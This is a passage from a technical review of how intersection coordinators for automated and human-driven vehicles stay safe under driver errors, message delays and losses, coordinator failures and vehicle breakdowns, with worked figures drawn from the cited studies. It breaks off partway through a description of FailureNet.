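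The safe-following condition is unrealistic in a queue. Because the reaction term does not shrink as cars slow down, even stationary drivers would have to leave 27.5 m from the front of one car to the front of the next. In *A Spatial-Domain Coordinated Control Method for CAVs at Unsignalized Intersections*, Zhao, Murgovski and colleagues (2024) use a more typical rule for their simulated drivers, who aim for a gap of 2 m plus the distance they travel in 1.4 seconds. This gives 23 m at 15 m/s but only 9 m at 5 m/s. A proof that used the car's actual speed would fit real queues better, but it would have to allow for drivers who speed up.

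Crash records suggest that some drivers follow too closely or pay too little attention, even at normal speeds. IIHS cites a study of red-light cameras in seven US cities, which found that right-angle crashes fell by 25 percent while rear-end crashes rose by 15 percent. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* attributes the increase to more sudden stops. If every driver met the safe-following condition, a sudden stop by the car in front would not cause a crash. IIHS expects the increase in rear-end crashes to shrink as automatic emergency braking becomes more common.

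The theorem also depends on the coordinator having correct information about each HDV. The coordinator infers the driver's path from the turn signal, so a car that turned left without signalling could cross the path of a CAV that already had permission. H-AIM avoids this problem by planning for every turn the lane allows. Errors in measuring position and speed are easier to handle. Errors of 0.5 m and 0.7 m/s, typical of the Ulm sensors, would add only about 2.3 m to the stopping distance in the example.

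Drivers turning right have no light to obey in this design, so they must judge for themselves whether the nearest vehicle on the path they will join could still stop. With half-second slots, they would have to wait if that vehicle was approaching at 15 m/s and was less than 54.5 m from the line. A human driver could easily misjudge that.

### Taking control at the last moment

Colombo, Ahn and Del Vecchio developed a guarantee that does not require drivers to behave safely. Their system, called a supervisor, lets people drive normally and takes over only when a crash would otherwise become unavoidable. It works only in cars that have a radio link and allow a computer to operate the brakes and accelerator.

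Ahn and Del Vecchio (2016), in *Safety Verification and Control for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections*, describe a supervisor that repeats these steps every 0.1 seconds:

1. Measure each car's position and speed, and how hard its driver is accelerating or braking.
2. Predict where the cars will be 0.1 seconds later if the drivers continue.
3. Check whether all the cars could still cross safely from there.
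4. If they could, save a plan for doing so and leave the drivers in control. If not, carry out the plan saved in the previous round.

The saved plan covers the whole crossing, so the rest of it will still be safe 0.1 seconds later. If the supervisor starts with a safe plan, it will therefore always have one.

The check in step 3 is a scheduling problem that takes too long to solve exactly when acceleration is modeled realistically, so Ahn and Del Vecchio use a conservative approximation. It in effect makes the conflict zones slightly larger, so the supervisor may intervene a little early. In a simulation with 20 vehicles and 48 conflict zones, each round took no more than 0.05 seconds.

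The supervisor should rarely interfere with an attentive driver. With the braking rate used earlier, a computer can stop a car from 15 m/s in 18.75 m, so it could wait until the car was about 20 m from an occupied zone. A driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds needs to notice the danger at least 41 m away, so a careful driver would already be braking by then. These figures assume a full stop for simplicity, whereas Ahn and Del Vecchio's model slows cars without ever stopping them completely. In the simulations from *Semi-autonomous Intersection Collision Avoidance through Job-shop Scheduling* (2015), the supervisor intervened just before a collision became unavoidable and returned control once the danger had passed.

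This approach reduces traffic flow only slightly because it doesn't require large gaps around every driver. But it doesn't improve the flow either, since it doesn't try to find an efficient crossing order. Late intervention also means hard braking, which could cause the van behind to hit the car. Ahn and Del Vecchio leave out rear-end collisions and assume one vehicle per lane, although Colombo and Del Vecchio had included such collisions in earlier work.

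The supervisor can't control an ordinary HDV. In *Robust Supervisors for Intersection Collision Avoidance in the Presence of Uncontrolled Vehicles*, it therefore calculates the earliest time the HDV could enter the intersection and the latest time it could leave, and keeps all controlled cars out between those times.

The length of that period depends heavily on what the driver might do. The paper's simulations limit uncontrolled drivers to gentle acceleration or braking of up to 0.5 m/s² and keep all cars between 1.39 and 13.9 m/s. Ignoring drag and measurement errors, an HDV travelling at 10 m/s, 50 m from a 5 m conflict zone, could enter after 4.5 seconds at the earliest and leave after 6.6 seconds at the latest, so the zone would be closed for 2.1 seconds. If the driver could accelerate or brake at 3 m/s², that period would grow to about 27 seconds, because the car might slow to 1.39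 m/s. New measurements would shorten it as the car approached, but the supervisor might already have had to slow other cars.

The same paper describes a laboratory test with three model cars. The supervisor could control two of them, and a person drove the third by remote control. None of the 509 recorded runs ended in a collision, but in 15 of them, about 3 percent, the supervisor couldn't find a safe action and the cars had to make an emergency stop. The researchers had left rare, large disturbances out of their assumed limits, because including them might have left no safe plan to start from in such a small space. The proof did not cover those 15 runs, in which the emergency stop kept the cars apart.

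This version also treats the whole intersection as one conflict zone, so cars must cross one at a time. Ahn and Del Vecchio's design with many conflict zones removes this restriction, but it assumes the supervisor can control every vehicle.

### Planning for a range of movements

A coordinator that can't control an HDV can still plan for everything the driver is likely to do. Zhao and colleagues' method does this at an intersection without traffic lights. It sets limits on the path and acceleration it expects from the HDV, whereas the learned methods described earlier make a single prediction. A driver turning left, for example, might cut the corner or swing wide.

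The planner uses these limits to calculate the earliest and latest times the HDV could reach each point. If the HDV is to go first, the CAV waits until the latest time the HDV could leave the conflict zone. If the CAV is to go first, it must leave the zone before the earliest time the HDV could arrive. The planner aims for an extra gap of 1.1 seconds and updates the plan every half second.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with three CAVs and an HDV turning left. They varied the HDV's path 100 times but kept its speed profile the same. No vehicles collided, and every gap was at least 1.1 seconds. The smallest gap was always exactly 1.1 seconds between two of the CAVs, but ranged from 1.29 to 3.05 seconds between one CAV and the HDV. Uncertainty about the driver's path therefore sometimes left the zone empty for almost two extra seconds.

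As in the Chalmers method, the safety gap is not a strict requirement. If a driver behaves unexpectedly, the planner can reduce the gap as far as zero, at a heavy penalty. In a larger test with six CAVs and two HDVs, the gap between a CAV and the HDV behind it started below 1.1 seconds because the simulated driver was following closely. The vehicles didn't collide, but a planner that can remove the safety gap offers a weaker guarantee than the supervisor's proof.

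Computing time also limits the method. A full calculation took up to 953 seconds when the objective was to keep the CAVs near their preferred speeds. A shortcut reduced this to at most 1.4 seconds with little loss of quality. But even with a further time-saving adjustment, planning for ten CAVs took 1.3 seconds on average, more than twice the interval between updates.

The method also assumes that the coordinator has data on where every vehicle is going and that a separate program has already set the crossing order. Zhao and colleagues leave the problem of human drivers who cross out of order for future work.

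In *A Collision-free Coordination Framework for Mixed-Vehicle Intersections*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2021) use a central planner to assign each CAV a "tunnel" of space and time. The CAV then replans its own trajectory to avoid HDVs. This could help when a driver goes out of turn, because the CAV doesn't have to wait for a new central plan, but it would still need enough room to stop.

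## What happens when messages are late or lost, or the coordinator stops?

Radio messages are sometimes lost. Under the reservation protocol this should only cause delay, because a CAV may not enter the intersection without a Confirm. If the Confirm is lost, the coordinator may keep some tiles empty for a vehicle that hasn't received permission to use them. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* also assumes that senders sign their messages digitally, so that receivers can detect corrupted messages and treat them as lost.

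This argument works because a CAV that receives no reply has no permission to enter. It is weaker once the CAV has a reservation, because the old permission still stands if no reply arrives. Suppose a CAV sends a Change-Request to swap its slot at 5.0 s for one at 4.0 s. The coordinator agrees and gives the 5.0 s slot to another vehicle, but its reply to the first CAV is lost. If that CAV keeps to its old reservation, both vehicles will arrive at 5.0 s. To be safe, the coordinator would have to hold both slots until the CAV acknowledged the change.

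Cancelling an instruction carries a similar risk. The Ulm planner might let the CAV from the north turn left ahead of the CAV from the south, and then abort the manoeuvre. If only the CAV from the south received the cancellation, both would act as if they had right of way and would have to rely on their own sensors to avoid a collision. Instructions that expired unless the coordinator renewed them would shorten the dangerous period.

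An emergency stop is the clearest case in which a lost message can cause a collision. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles* (2008), Dresner and Stone simulated crashes at an intersection with six lanes in each direction. On average, 1.77 vehicles crashed when every CAV received the coordinator's emergency signal, and 3.23 crashed when none did.

### Late commands

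A late message can be worse than a lost one, because the vehicle may act on it. The coordinator calculates a command for the position that a CAV has reported, but at 15 m/s the CAV travels another 2.25 m during a 150 ms delay. The lasting error depends on how much the command changes the CAV's speed. A CAV that should have slowed to 10 m/s ends up 0.75 m ahead of the plan, and one that should have stopped ends up 2.25 m ahead.

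First come, first served largely avoids this problem because the CAV proposes its own arrival time, but rejected vehicles have to keep sending requests. A coordinator that assigns speeds needs fewer messages but has to allow for the delay.

*Crossroads* (Andert, Khayatian and Shrivastava, 2017) measured this delay with eight one-tenth-scale cars, each 57 cm long. The coordinator's calculation took up to 135 ms when four cars arrived at once, and the radio added 15 ms. At its top speed of 3 m/s, a car travels 45 cm in the total of 150 ms. Control errors added 7.5 cm and clock errors 0.3 cm.

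The simplest remedy is to pad every reservation by the distance a car could travel during the longest expected delay. With padding in front and behind for all these errors, a 57 cm car takes up about 1.6 m. In the earlier tile example, padding both cars' times by 0.15 seconds on each side would block car B from entering for 1.93 seconds instead of 1.33.

Crossroads avoids the padding for delay by telling each car exactly when to act:

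1. The car synchronises its clock with the coordinator's.
2. It sends its position and speed, along with the time at which it measured them.
3. The coordinator adds the longest expected delay to that time and tells the car to change speed at that moment.
4. The car keeps its old speed until then. If it receives no reply in time, it slows down and asks again.

A car travelling at 15 m/s that reports from 60 m away will act 150 ms later, when it is 57.75 m from the line, whether the reply took 20 ms or 140 ms.

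In the tests with scale cars, average delay was 1.24 times better with Crossroads than with padding when the cars arrived together, and 1.08 times better when they were well spread out. For the paper's simulation of 160 cars, the abstract puts Crossroads' average throughput at 1.62 times that of padding, but the results section gives 1.62 as the largest difference and 1.36 as the average. Compared with Dresner and Stone's reservation system, the average is 1.36 in the abstract and 1.15 in the results section.

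The lower figures seem safer to use. Khayatian and others reported throughput gains of up to 36 percent over conventional methods in a 2020 extension called Crossroads+. In the 2017 simulations, "throughput" also means the number of cars divided by their total waiting time, so a ratio of 1.36 means about 26 percent less waiting. It doesn't show that 36 percent more cars could cross in an hour.

### Letting the car correct its own errors

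Crossroads controls when a car changes speed but doesn't ensure that the car arrives on time. If a slope or a gust of wind slows the car, it returns to its assigned speed but doesn't make up the lost distance. In one test, such a disturbance and small errors in the coordinator's model of the car left a 60 cm car 54 cm out of position when it entered the intersection.

In 2018, Khayatian, Mehrabian and Shrivastava, in *RIM*, proposed assigning an arrival time and an arrival speed instead. RIM stands for Robust Intersection Management. Each car plans its own approach and keeps correcting its position as it drives. It chooses the plan with the smallest total of squared acceleration, which means that its acceleration changes at a steady rate:

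a(t) = At + B

If the car has distance D and time T left, is travelling at v₀ and must arrive at v₁, then

A = 6[T(v₀ + v₁) − 2D] / T³

B = [6D − 2T(2v₀ + v₁)] / T²

For example, suppose a car is 60 m from the line at 15 m/s, and the coordinator tells it to arrive in 5 seconds at the same speed. The car first brakes at 3.6 m/s², slows to 10.5 m/s halfway through, and then speeds up again. If the instruction arrives half a second late, the car has 52.5 m and 4.5 seconds left. It then first brakes at 4.4 m/s² and slows to 10 m/s, but still arrives on time at 15 m/s.

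Before assigning an arrival time, the coordinator checks that the car could meet it even after the longest allowed delay, while staying within the limits on speed and acceleration and keeping clear of the car in front. If the car couldn't, the coordinator chooses a later time.

Khayatian and colleagues set the longest allowed delay at 1.256 seconds, made up of 56 ms for the calculation and 600 ms for each of two radio trips. Crossroads had allowed only 15 ms for the same model of radio. A worst case estimated from a few dozen tests may be too low, so a car under RIM ignores any reply that arrives after the limit.

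Over 50 runs, Khayatian and colleagues found that RIM's average position error was 18 times smaller than that of Crossroads. Throughput was 2.7 times higher, mainly because RIM lets a turning car slow down later in its approach. Under Crossroads, the car has to drive the whole approach at a speed that is safe for the turn, which also slows the cars behind it. In simulation, removing the extra padding for position errors raised throughput by at most 5 percent with one lane and 8 percent with three, so RIM's tolerance of errors mainly improves safety.

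### Delay and loss on current equipment

The radio link now accounts for little of the delay. *VALISENS* (2025) reports an average one-way delay of 3 ms and a maximum of 5 ms at a test bed in Dresden. A car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 cm in 5 ms. *Measurement-Based Performance Evaluation of SmartRSUs with Heterogeneous Antenna Architectures for V2X Communications* (2026) reports averages of about 1 to 4 ms, depending on how the radio encoded the data, but the test vehicle was stationary and near the roadside unit.

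Calculation takes longer than radio transmission. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on a Tokyo campus in which the roadside computer took about 42 ms to make a decision. A car at 15 m/s travels 63 cm in that time. Some of the planners described earlier need more than a second, during which the car travels over 15 m, so a faster radio would hardly shorten their total delay.

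Message loss in heavy traffic is less certain. In *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data*, Arockiasamy and Vinel (2026) simulated a radio in every vehicle in drone recordings of 8,233 vehicles at four German intersections and over 110,000 on highways. They found that regular status broadcasts remained workable, and that artificial traffic data may exaggerate how crowded the radio channel gets. This is encouraging, but a coordinator also has to answer requests, which adds messages. A field test would need many equipped vehicles, and few production vehicles send even these status broadcasts.

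Average loss rates can also hide long gaps between messages. *Exploiting Repetitions and Interference Cancellation for the 6G-V2X Sidelink Autonomous Mode* (2026) uses the term "wireless blind spot" for the time without updates when several messages in a row are lost. The paper defines radio range as the distance within which at least 95 percent of messages arrive. If a car sends 10 messages a second and loses 5 percent of them at random, it will lose three in a row about once every 14 minutes. But losses aren't always random, and a parked truck could block every message until the car has passed it.

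### Clocks, positions and hidden cars

Timestamps are useful only if the clocks agree. Clocks agreed to within 1 ms in the Crossroads tests and 10 ms in the RIM tests. A car moving at 15 m/s travels 1.5 cm and 15 cm in those times. Under RIM, a car that can't synchronise its clock slows down and stops at the line. An undetected clock error is more dangerous. In the tile example, an error of 0.1 seconds could eliminate the whole gap between cars A and B.

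Roadside sensors could catch such an error by showing that a car isn't at the position it reports. *R2IM* (Dedinsky, 2019) adds this kind of check to RIM. The coordinator calculates a range of acceptable positions around each car's planned position, and if the sensors detect a car outside its range, the coordinator changes the other cars' instructions. In simulations of serious vehicle faults, RIM failed in roughly 3 to 16 percent of runs, while Dedinsky's version had no collisions. But it leaves longer intervals between cars, and it handled less traffic than RIM at every flow rate tested.

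A human-driven vehicle (HDV) doesn't report its position, so the coordinator can't check its sensor readings against one. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a test with four small-scale connected and automated vehicles (CAVs) and one HDV, all limited to 0.5 m/s. Radio messages compensated for unstable roadside perception of the CAVs, but the coordinator had only its sensors to detect the HDV. A sensor fault that is harmless with a CAV could therefore leave the coordinator unaware of an HDV.

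Roadside sensors can also have blind spots. The Tokyo system used roadside lidar to detect pedestrians hidden from approaching cars, and its test vehicle stopped 8.5 m from them. But a bus next to a sensor could hide a car from it. If the car emerged from behind the bus at 10 m/s, 20 m from the line, it would enter the intersection in two seconds. H-AIM can approve a conflicting CAV up to 3.5 seconds ahead, so it might have approved one before the car appeared. A cautious coordinator would treat the hidden stretch of road as occupied, and would need to do so less often if there were sensors on several corners.

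These problems remain unsolved. *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility*, a review from October 2026, lists perception errors and radio reliability among the obstacles to guiding automated vehicles through roundabouts.

### When the coordinator stops

A single coordinator is also a single point of failure, since it might lose power, crash or receive more requests than it can handle. If it stops replying, CAVs without reservations stop at the line. Overload can have much the same effect because replies arrive too late to use, and vehicles that resend their requests add to the load. In the simulations by Andert and colleagues, Dresner and Stone's system needed up to 16 times as much computation as Crossroads.

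A software fault that leaves the coordinator running is more dangerous than one that stops it. If the coordinator's list of reservations is wrong, it could assign the same tile to two vehicles, and neither could tell from its Confirm that anything was wrong. US traffic signals guard against a similar fault with a separate device that switches the lights to flashing if conflicting directions get a green. Similarly, an independent program could check each Confirm against the existing reservations.

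After a failure, traffic needs another set of rules. The main options are as follows.

| Fallback | What vehicles do | What must still work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing red | Stop, then take turns | Power for the lights | Long queues in heavy traffic |
| Ordinary signal timing | Obey the colours | A separate signal controller, and CAVs that can recognise the lights | The usual delays of a traffic light |
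| Onboard driving | CAVs use their own sensors and the normal right-of-way rules | Each vehicle's own equipment | No shared view, and drivers may not know that anything has changed |

Ordinary signal timing seems the best choice for a busy intersection. In simulations from *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008), a four-way stop with one lane in each direction broke down above 0.35 vehicles a second, or 21 a minute, while a traffic light handled more.

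The most dangerous time may be the first few seconds after the coordinator stops, when some CAVs still have reservations. These reservations remain compatible with one another, so it's usually safest to let the vehicles finish crossing. The risk is that other vehicles will start following the fallback rules before the intersection is clear. H-AIM limits reservations to 3.5 seconds ahead, so if crossing takes two seconds, the last vehicle with a reservation would be clear within 5.5 seconds. If the coordinator accepted reservations 20 seconds ahead, everyone else would have to wait about 22 seconds.

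A separate signal controller with a battery could manage this handover. It would turn every green light amber for long enough to let through drivers who can't stop, about 3.1 seconds in the earlier example at 15 m/s. It would then keep all lights red until the last possible reservation had expired, before starting its normal cycle. It would need the limit on reservations stored in advance, because the failed coordinator couldn't supply it. It also shouldn't keep any light green or amber for longer than the coordinator had planned, since a CAV might have a reservation for just after the change to red.

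If the lights lost power too, a driver might treat the dark intersection as an all-way stop and pull out in front of a CAV crossing at full speed. The CAV might not brake, because Dresner and Stone's vehicles normally ignore other vehicles they detect inside the intersection. They do this because the planned close passes look like imminent collisions.

The danger also depends on how much of the plan each vehicle already has. A CAV that has received a Confirm can finish crossing without further messages. In the Tokyo system, the roadside computer controls the vehicle's speed and steering until it has crossed, so the vehicle would have to take over immediately if the commands stopped halfway.

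*Synchronous Management of Mixed Traffic at Signalized Intersections towards Sustainable Road Transportation* (Reddy, Almeida et al., 2023) describes a system with no advance reservations. The system admits at most one vehicle from each lane at a time, and admits more only after exit sensors detect that all of them have left. CAVs receive permission by both radio and traffic light. If the controller failed, only the few vehicles it had just admitted would be affected.

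In simulations with a top speed of 30 km/h, this system handled up to 14.4 percent more traffic than the best of four other signal control methods. But Reddy and colleagues assume that the wired links to the sensors never lose or delay a message. If a sensor missed a departing vehicle, all the other vehicles could be left waiting.

### Doing without a coordinator

Vehicles that agree on the crossing order among themselves don't depend on a coordinator. In the protocol from *Replacing the Stop Sign*, each CAV starts to broadcast a Claim when it is within 75 m of the intersection. The Claim includes the CAV's lane and turn, when it will enter and leave, and whether it has stopped at the line. The CAV must broadcast for at least 0.4 seconds before it enters.

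A stopped vehicle has priority over a moving one. If two moving vehicles have conflicting Claims, the one that will leave the intersection first has priority. If both have stopped, the one on the right goes first. If that doesn't settle it, a vehicle going straight has priority over one that is turning. If they are still tied, the vehicle with the lower identification number goes first.

In this system, a CAV may enter if it receives no objection, so lost messages can cause collisions. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues tested this in half-hour simulations with 0.3 vehicles a second. The system behaved normally when it lost less than 40 percent of messages. Collisions occurred in 5 of 1,200 simulations with losses between 40 and 60 percent, and in 7 of 200 with losses of 70 percent. Repetition helps explain why collisions were so rare. A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s takes five seconds to cover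 the last 75 m and repeats its Claim throughout. Repetition wouldn't help if a building blocked the signal for all five seconds.

The protocol could also serve as a fallback, but a CAV using it at an unfamiliar intersection tries to contact a coordinator and, if it gets no reply, assumes that there isn't one. If the coordinator was working and only the messages were lost, the CAV might enter while others were crossing with reservations. It would be safer to switch to the protocol only after a positive sign that the coordinator had failed, such as flashing lights.

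Without a coordinator, the intersection also has less capacity. The protocol caused almost no delay below 0.2 vehicles a second, but queues began to build at about 0.4. A shorter version of the paper by VanMiddlesworth and colleagues puts the limit at 0.7, twice the limit for a four-way stop. Both versions recommend the protocol only for quiet intersections, where a coordinator would cost too much.

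Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden (2024), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols*, prove that vehicles can avoid collisions, and that every vehicle will eventually cross, even if some transmitters fail. They treat older vehicles that can't broadcast in much the same way as vehicles with broken transmitters. But in the failures they analyse, every vehicle still receives messages and follows the protocol, and an ordinary HDV does neither. Huang and Hou (2025), in *The Optimal Control Algorithm of Connected and Automated Vehicles at Roundabouts*, account for late messages by including the delay in their model of how each vehicle moves, again for vehicles that communicate.

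VanMiddlesworth and colleagues suggest that human drivers could give way to all approaching vehicles, as they would at a two-way stop. They expect the wait to be only a few seconds in light traffic. CAVs would need a visible marking so drivers could recognise them. At the crossing with five vehicles, the car from the east would have to wait for all three CAVs. If its driver pulled out anyway, each CAV would have to detect the car with its own sensors, because there would be no roadside camera to warn them.

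## What happens when a vehicle breaks down or disobeys?

A CAV with a valid reservation, a correct clock and a perfect radio link can still burst a tyre halfway across the intersection. Safety buffers allow for small errors in position, but no practical buffer is large enough for a car that stops suddenly in the path of others. Dresner and Stone simulated the aftermath of such a failure in the study mentioned earlier.

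### One stopped car

They tested intersections with three to six lanes in each direction and reported the results for three and six. Total traffic was near the most the coordinator could handle, at five vehicles a second with three lanes and ten with six. In each run, they picked a random point inside the intersection, drew one line through it from north to south and another from east to west, and crashed the first vehicle to cross either line. That vehicle stopped instantly and stayed there. Any vehicle that touched a crashed one also crashed and stopped. They counted the crashed vehicles for 60 seconds and averaged over many runs. The totals in the table include the first vehicle.

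| Coordinator's response | 3 lanes, all CAVs | 6 lanes, all CAVs | 3 lanes, 5% HDVs | 6 lanes, 5% HDVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 | 19.3 | 49.3 |
| Stops granting reservations | 2.63 | 3.23 | 2.23 | 2.35 |
| Also warns every vehicle | 1.36 | 1.77 | 1.22 | 1.50 |

With no response, vehicles at the six-lane intersection were still colliding when the 60 seconds ran out, so the total would have risen above 90.9. At the three-lane intersection, the total levelled off after about 50 seconds because wrecks had filled the space.

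The totals are lower with some human drivers. Dresner and Stone suggest this is because the coordinator leaves more room around HDVs and the simulated human drivers don't drive blindly into the intersection. But these runs also had only a third of the traffic, which could explain much of the difference. At the six-lane intersection, about 200 vehicles would arrive in a minute instead of 600.

Refusing new reservations prevents most of the crashes, because a CAV without one stops at the line. This makes no difference for about the first three seconds, because the vehicles arriving then already have reservations, but the warning helps with those vehicles. Dresner and Stone added up the squares of the collision speeds as a rough measure of damage. Refusing reservations reduced this total by a factor of more than 25, and warning every vehicle halved what remained.

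These results assume that the coordinator learns of the crash at once. A crashed car could send a distress signal automatically, using a device like the one that triggers an airbag. Detecting the crash with cameras would probably take longer, and inferring it from a missing Done message might take longer still. In the journal version of the study, Dresner and Stone (2008) delayed the coordinator's response by up to five seconds. Each second of delay did about as much harm as having 20 percent of vehicles miss the warning. With a five-second delay, about as many vehicles crashed when all of them were warned as when the coordinator refused reservations immediately but sent no warning.

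### Cars that ignore their own sensors

The pile-ups were so large because Dresner and Stone's cars ignore other vehicles inside the intersection, so that they don't brake for planned close passes. This is harmless as long as every vehicle follows the plan, but if one stops, the others still have valid reservations, so they keep going and hit it.

The coordinator's warning, called Emergency-Stop, switches this behaviour off. A car that can still stop before the line does so, even if it has a reservation. A car already in the intersection starts using its sensors again and brakes only if it detects an imminent collision. The coordinator also turns every light red for human drivers.

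Dresner and Stone's first idea was to make every car brake on receiving the warning, but they concluded that this would be more dangerous. Suppose the wreck is at the edge of the intersection and ten other cars are about to leave without going near it. If all ten brake, cars that are too close to the intersection to stop before entering will face eleven obstacles instead of one. This reasoning is convincing for a crowded intersection, although they give no crash figures for making every car brake.

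The coordinator can't solve the problem by revoking reservations either. According to Dresner and Stone, a CAV would have no incentive to acknowledge that it had lost its slot, so the coordinator could never confirm that the slot was free.

### Would there be fewer crashes than today?

Dresner and Stone estimate that their system would reduce intersection collisions by over 80 percent. They start from a 2002 report for FHWA that blamed driver error for over 95 percent of all crashes. If automated driving eliminated those, about 5 percent would remain. They assume that each remaining crash would involve 3.23 vehicles, their worst result with reservations stopped, and that each crash today involves only one. The number of crashed vehicles, as a fraction of today's, would then be

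0.05 × 3.23 ≈ 0.16

This is a reduction of 84 percent, so the arithmetic supports the claim. Without the safety measures, the same calculation gives 0.05 × 90.9 ≈ 4.5, or about four and a half times as many crashed vehicles as today.

Assuming one vehicle per crash today makes the system look worse than it should. If today's crashes involved two vehicles on average, the result would be 8 percent instead of 16.

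Several other assumptions make it look better:

- The software causes no new crashes. If it did, the whole benefit would disappear once these reached about 26 percent of today's number, since (0.05 + 0.26) × 3.23 ≈ 1.
- The coordinator detects every crash immediately.
- Every failure is a sudden stop. Dresner and Stone did not test a stuck accelerator, failed brakes or locked steering.
- No human drivers remain to make mistakes.

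The last assumption rules out mixed traffic. If people drove half the vehicles and caused crashes at today's rate, half the crashes caused by driver error and all those with other causes would remain, about 52.5 percent of today's total. At 2.35 vehicles per crash, the number of vehicles in crashes would be 1.23 times today's if each crash now involves one vehicle, or 0.62 times if each involves two. This is a rough estimate, because the 2.35 figure comes from traffic with only 5 percent HDVs, but the 80 percent reduction clearly doesn't apply to an intersection where people still drive many of the vehicles.

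### Planning the escape in advance

A warning is of limited use to a car that is too close to stop. *Evasion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections* (Au, Fok and colleagues, 2012) proposes deciding, before such cars enter the intersection, what they should do.

In one example, vehicle B loses power in the middle of the intersection and vehicle A has to swerve around it. The best response is for A to turn right while vehicles C and D continue. If A wrongly expects C to turn left, A may turn left itself and hit C. If a slow vehicle is just ahead on A's right, A may have no escape route. The coordinator therefore has to keep one clear before anything goes wrong.

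Au and colleagues add these steps to the reservation system:

1. When a CAV requests a crossing, the coordinator checks the tiles on its path as usual.
2. It simulates a list of failures, such as a burst tyre, a stuck accelerator or a loss of power, at every moment of the crossing.
3. For each failure, it looks for a plan that saves every other vehicle in the intersection or too close to stop. Each vehicle can either carry on or brake while steering in one of seven directions, up to 60 degrees to either side.
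4. If every failure has a plan, the coordinator reserves the tiles that the plans need and sends a Confirm. Otherwise it sends a Reject.

Plans for different failures can use the same tiles, because the coordinator would carry out only one of them. The search could still become slow, because six vehicles with eight options each have 262,144 possible combinations, and the coordinator may have to search them for each possible failure at every moment.

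Once a plan is under way, it should prevent any more vehicles from colliding. This guarantee covers only listed failures that occur one at a time and that the coordinator detects within a fixed time. In all other cases, vehicles have to respond without a prepared plan.

Au and colleagues tested escape plans with two small robots. When the first stalled in the intersection, the second ran into it, but with an escape plan the second turned left and missed it. This demonstrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how it would perform at a busy intersection, and they left the effect on capacity for future work. The method is also only for automated vehicles. An HDV's driver couldn't receive an escape plan, so the coordinator would have to keep clear every path the driver might take and would presumably reject more requests.

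Au and colleagues saw no obvious way to protect against every possible failure "unless only one vehicle is allowed in the intersection at a time". R2IM, which adds roadside checks to RIM, imposes almost exactly that limit.

### Leaving room for a rogue vehicle

Dedinsky, Khayatian and others at Arizona State University published a fuller version of R2IM in 2020. It classes a CAV as "rogue" if the vehicle strays too far from its expected position, whatever the cause. The university's *Smart transportation systems need to reckon with rogues* gives two innocent examples: a car that swerves to avoid a collision while approaching the intersection, and one whose faulty sensor misreports its speed.

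R2IM depends on each vehicle's point of no return, the last place from which it can stop without entering the intersection. For a car with speed v, maximum braking b and length L, the distance from this point to the intersection, measured from the car's centre, is

v²/(2b) + L/2

For a 5 m car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s², the point of no return is 21.25 m from the intersection. The full formula adds distance for delays in detecting the rogue vehicle and warning others.

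The coordinator spaces cars so that each one reaches its point of no return only after the car ahead has left the intersection. If the car ahead stops suddenly inside the intersection, the next car can therefore still stop at the line.

The other rule protects the leading car if the next one suddenly accelerates. When the leading car reaches its point of no return, the next car must be far enough away that, even at top speed, it can't reach the intersection before the leading car has left. In this example, the leading car needs 2.9 seconds to get from its point of no return to the far side of a 20 m crossing, so the next car must be at least 44 m from the intersection. If the next car accelerates after the leading car reaches its point of no return, it will arrive too late to hit the leading car. If it accelerates earlier, the leading car can still stop. The printed proof seems to swap these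 two cases, but the rule still supports its conclusion.

These rules apply even when the two paths don't conflict, so they greatly reduce capacity. At the speeds in this example, at most one car can enter every 2.9 seconds, or about 21 a minute. In Dedinsky and colleagues' simulations, R2IM handled traffic better than a traffic light at up to about three cars per lane per minute, but worse above that rate.

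R2IM treats a loss of contact more cautiously than Dresner and Stone's system does. The coordinator continuously broadcasts whether there is an emergency. If a CAV stops receiving this message, it assumes there is an emergency and brakes, unless it has passed its point of no return. In Dresner and Stone's system, a CAV that misses the warning continues as normal. However, in R2IM a radio fault can halt traffic even when every vehicle is working properly.

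In a test with one-tenth-scale cars, the researchers made the second car accelerate at different moments, and the two always stayed more than half a metre apart. They also simulated 500 random faults over 20 hours of traffic. Of these, 110 could have caused a crash, but none did. Zero crashes in 110 cases is compatible with a failure rate of almost 3 percent, so the proof is stronger evidence than the simulation.

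The proof assumes one rogue vehicle at a time and covers only the inside of the intersection, so it doesn't cover a car that swerves into oncoming traffic on the approach. Human-driven vehicles (HDVs) add a further difficulty because they have no assigned trajectory to stray from. The coordinator would have to treat each HDV as a possible rogue, and at the crossing with five vehicles, the car from the east and the van could both go rogue at once.

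### Getting traffic moving again

In R2IM's simulations, the broken-down car disappears after 10 seconds. A tow truck would take much longer, and meanwhile the other vehicles could block one another. *A-DRIVE* (2022) describes a way to detect and clear such deadlocks. One version relies on radio messages between vehicles, and another uses each automated vehicle's own sensors so that it can work in mixed traffic. *Resilient Intersection Management with Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance* (Worrawichaipat, Gerding and colleagues) describes a method meant to keep as many vehicles as possible moving past an obstruction, with the vehicles doing most of the computing. *Fault-Tolerant Cooperative Driving at Signal-Free Intersections* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues) uses a set of rules to limit the effects of a failure and restore normal traffic afterwards.

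Vehicles that work properly but don't cooperate can also cause long delays. In simulations from *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023), two to eight uncooperative CAVs raised the average travel time to about 4.5 to 5 minutes. When the system rescheduled traffic according to lane priority, the average was at most 74 seconds.

### Recognising a dangerous driver on the approach

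If the coordinator could identify a failing vehicle before it reached the intersection, it could hold the others back in time. *Infrastructure-based End-to-End Learning and Prevention of Driver Failure* (Buckman, Sreeram and colleagues, 2023) presents FailureNet, a neural network that identifies failing vehicles in advance using only their recent positions and headings. It needs no messages from the vehicles, so in principle it could also monitor human-driven vehicles.

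The researchers trained it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in a one-tenth-scale city, where they could cause failures safely. They used four kinds:

- random errors in steering and speed
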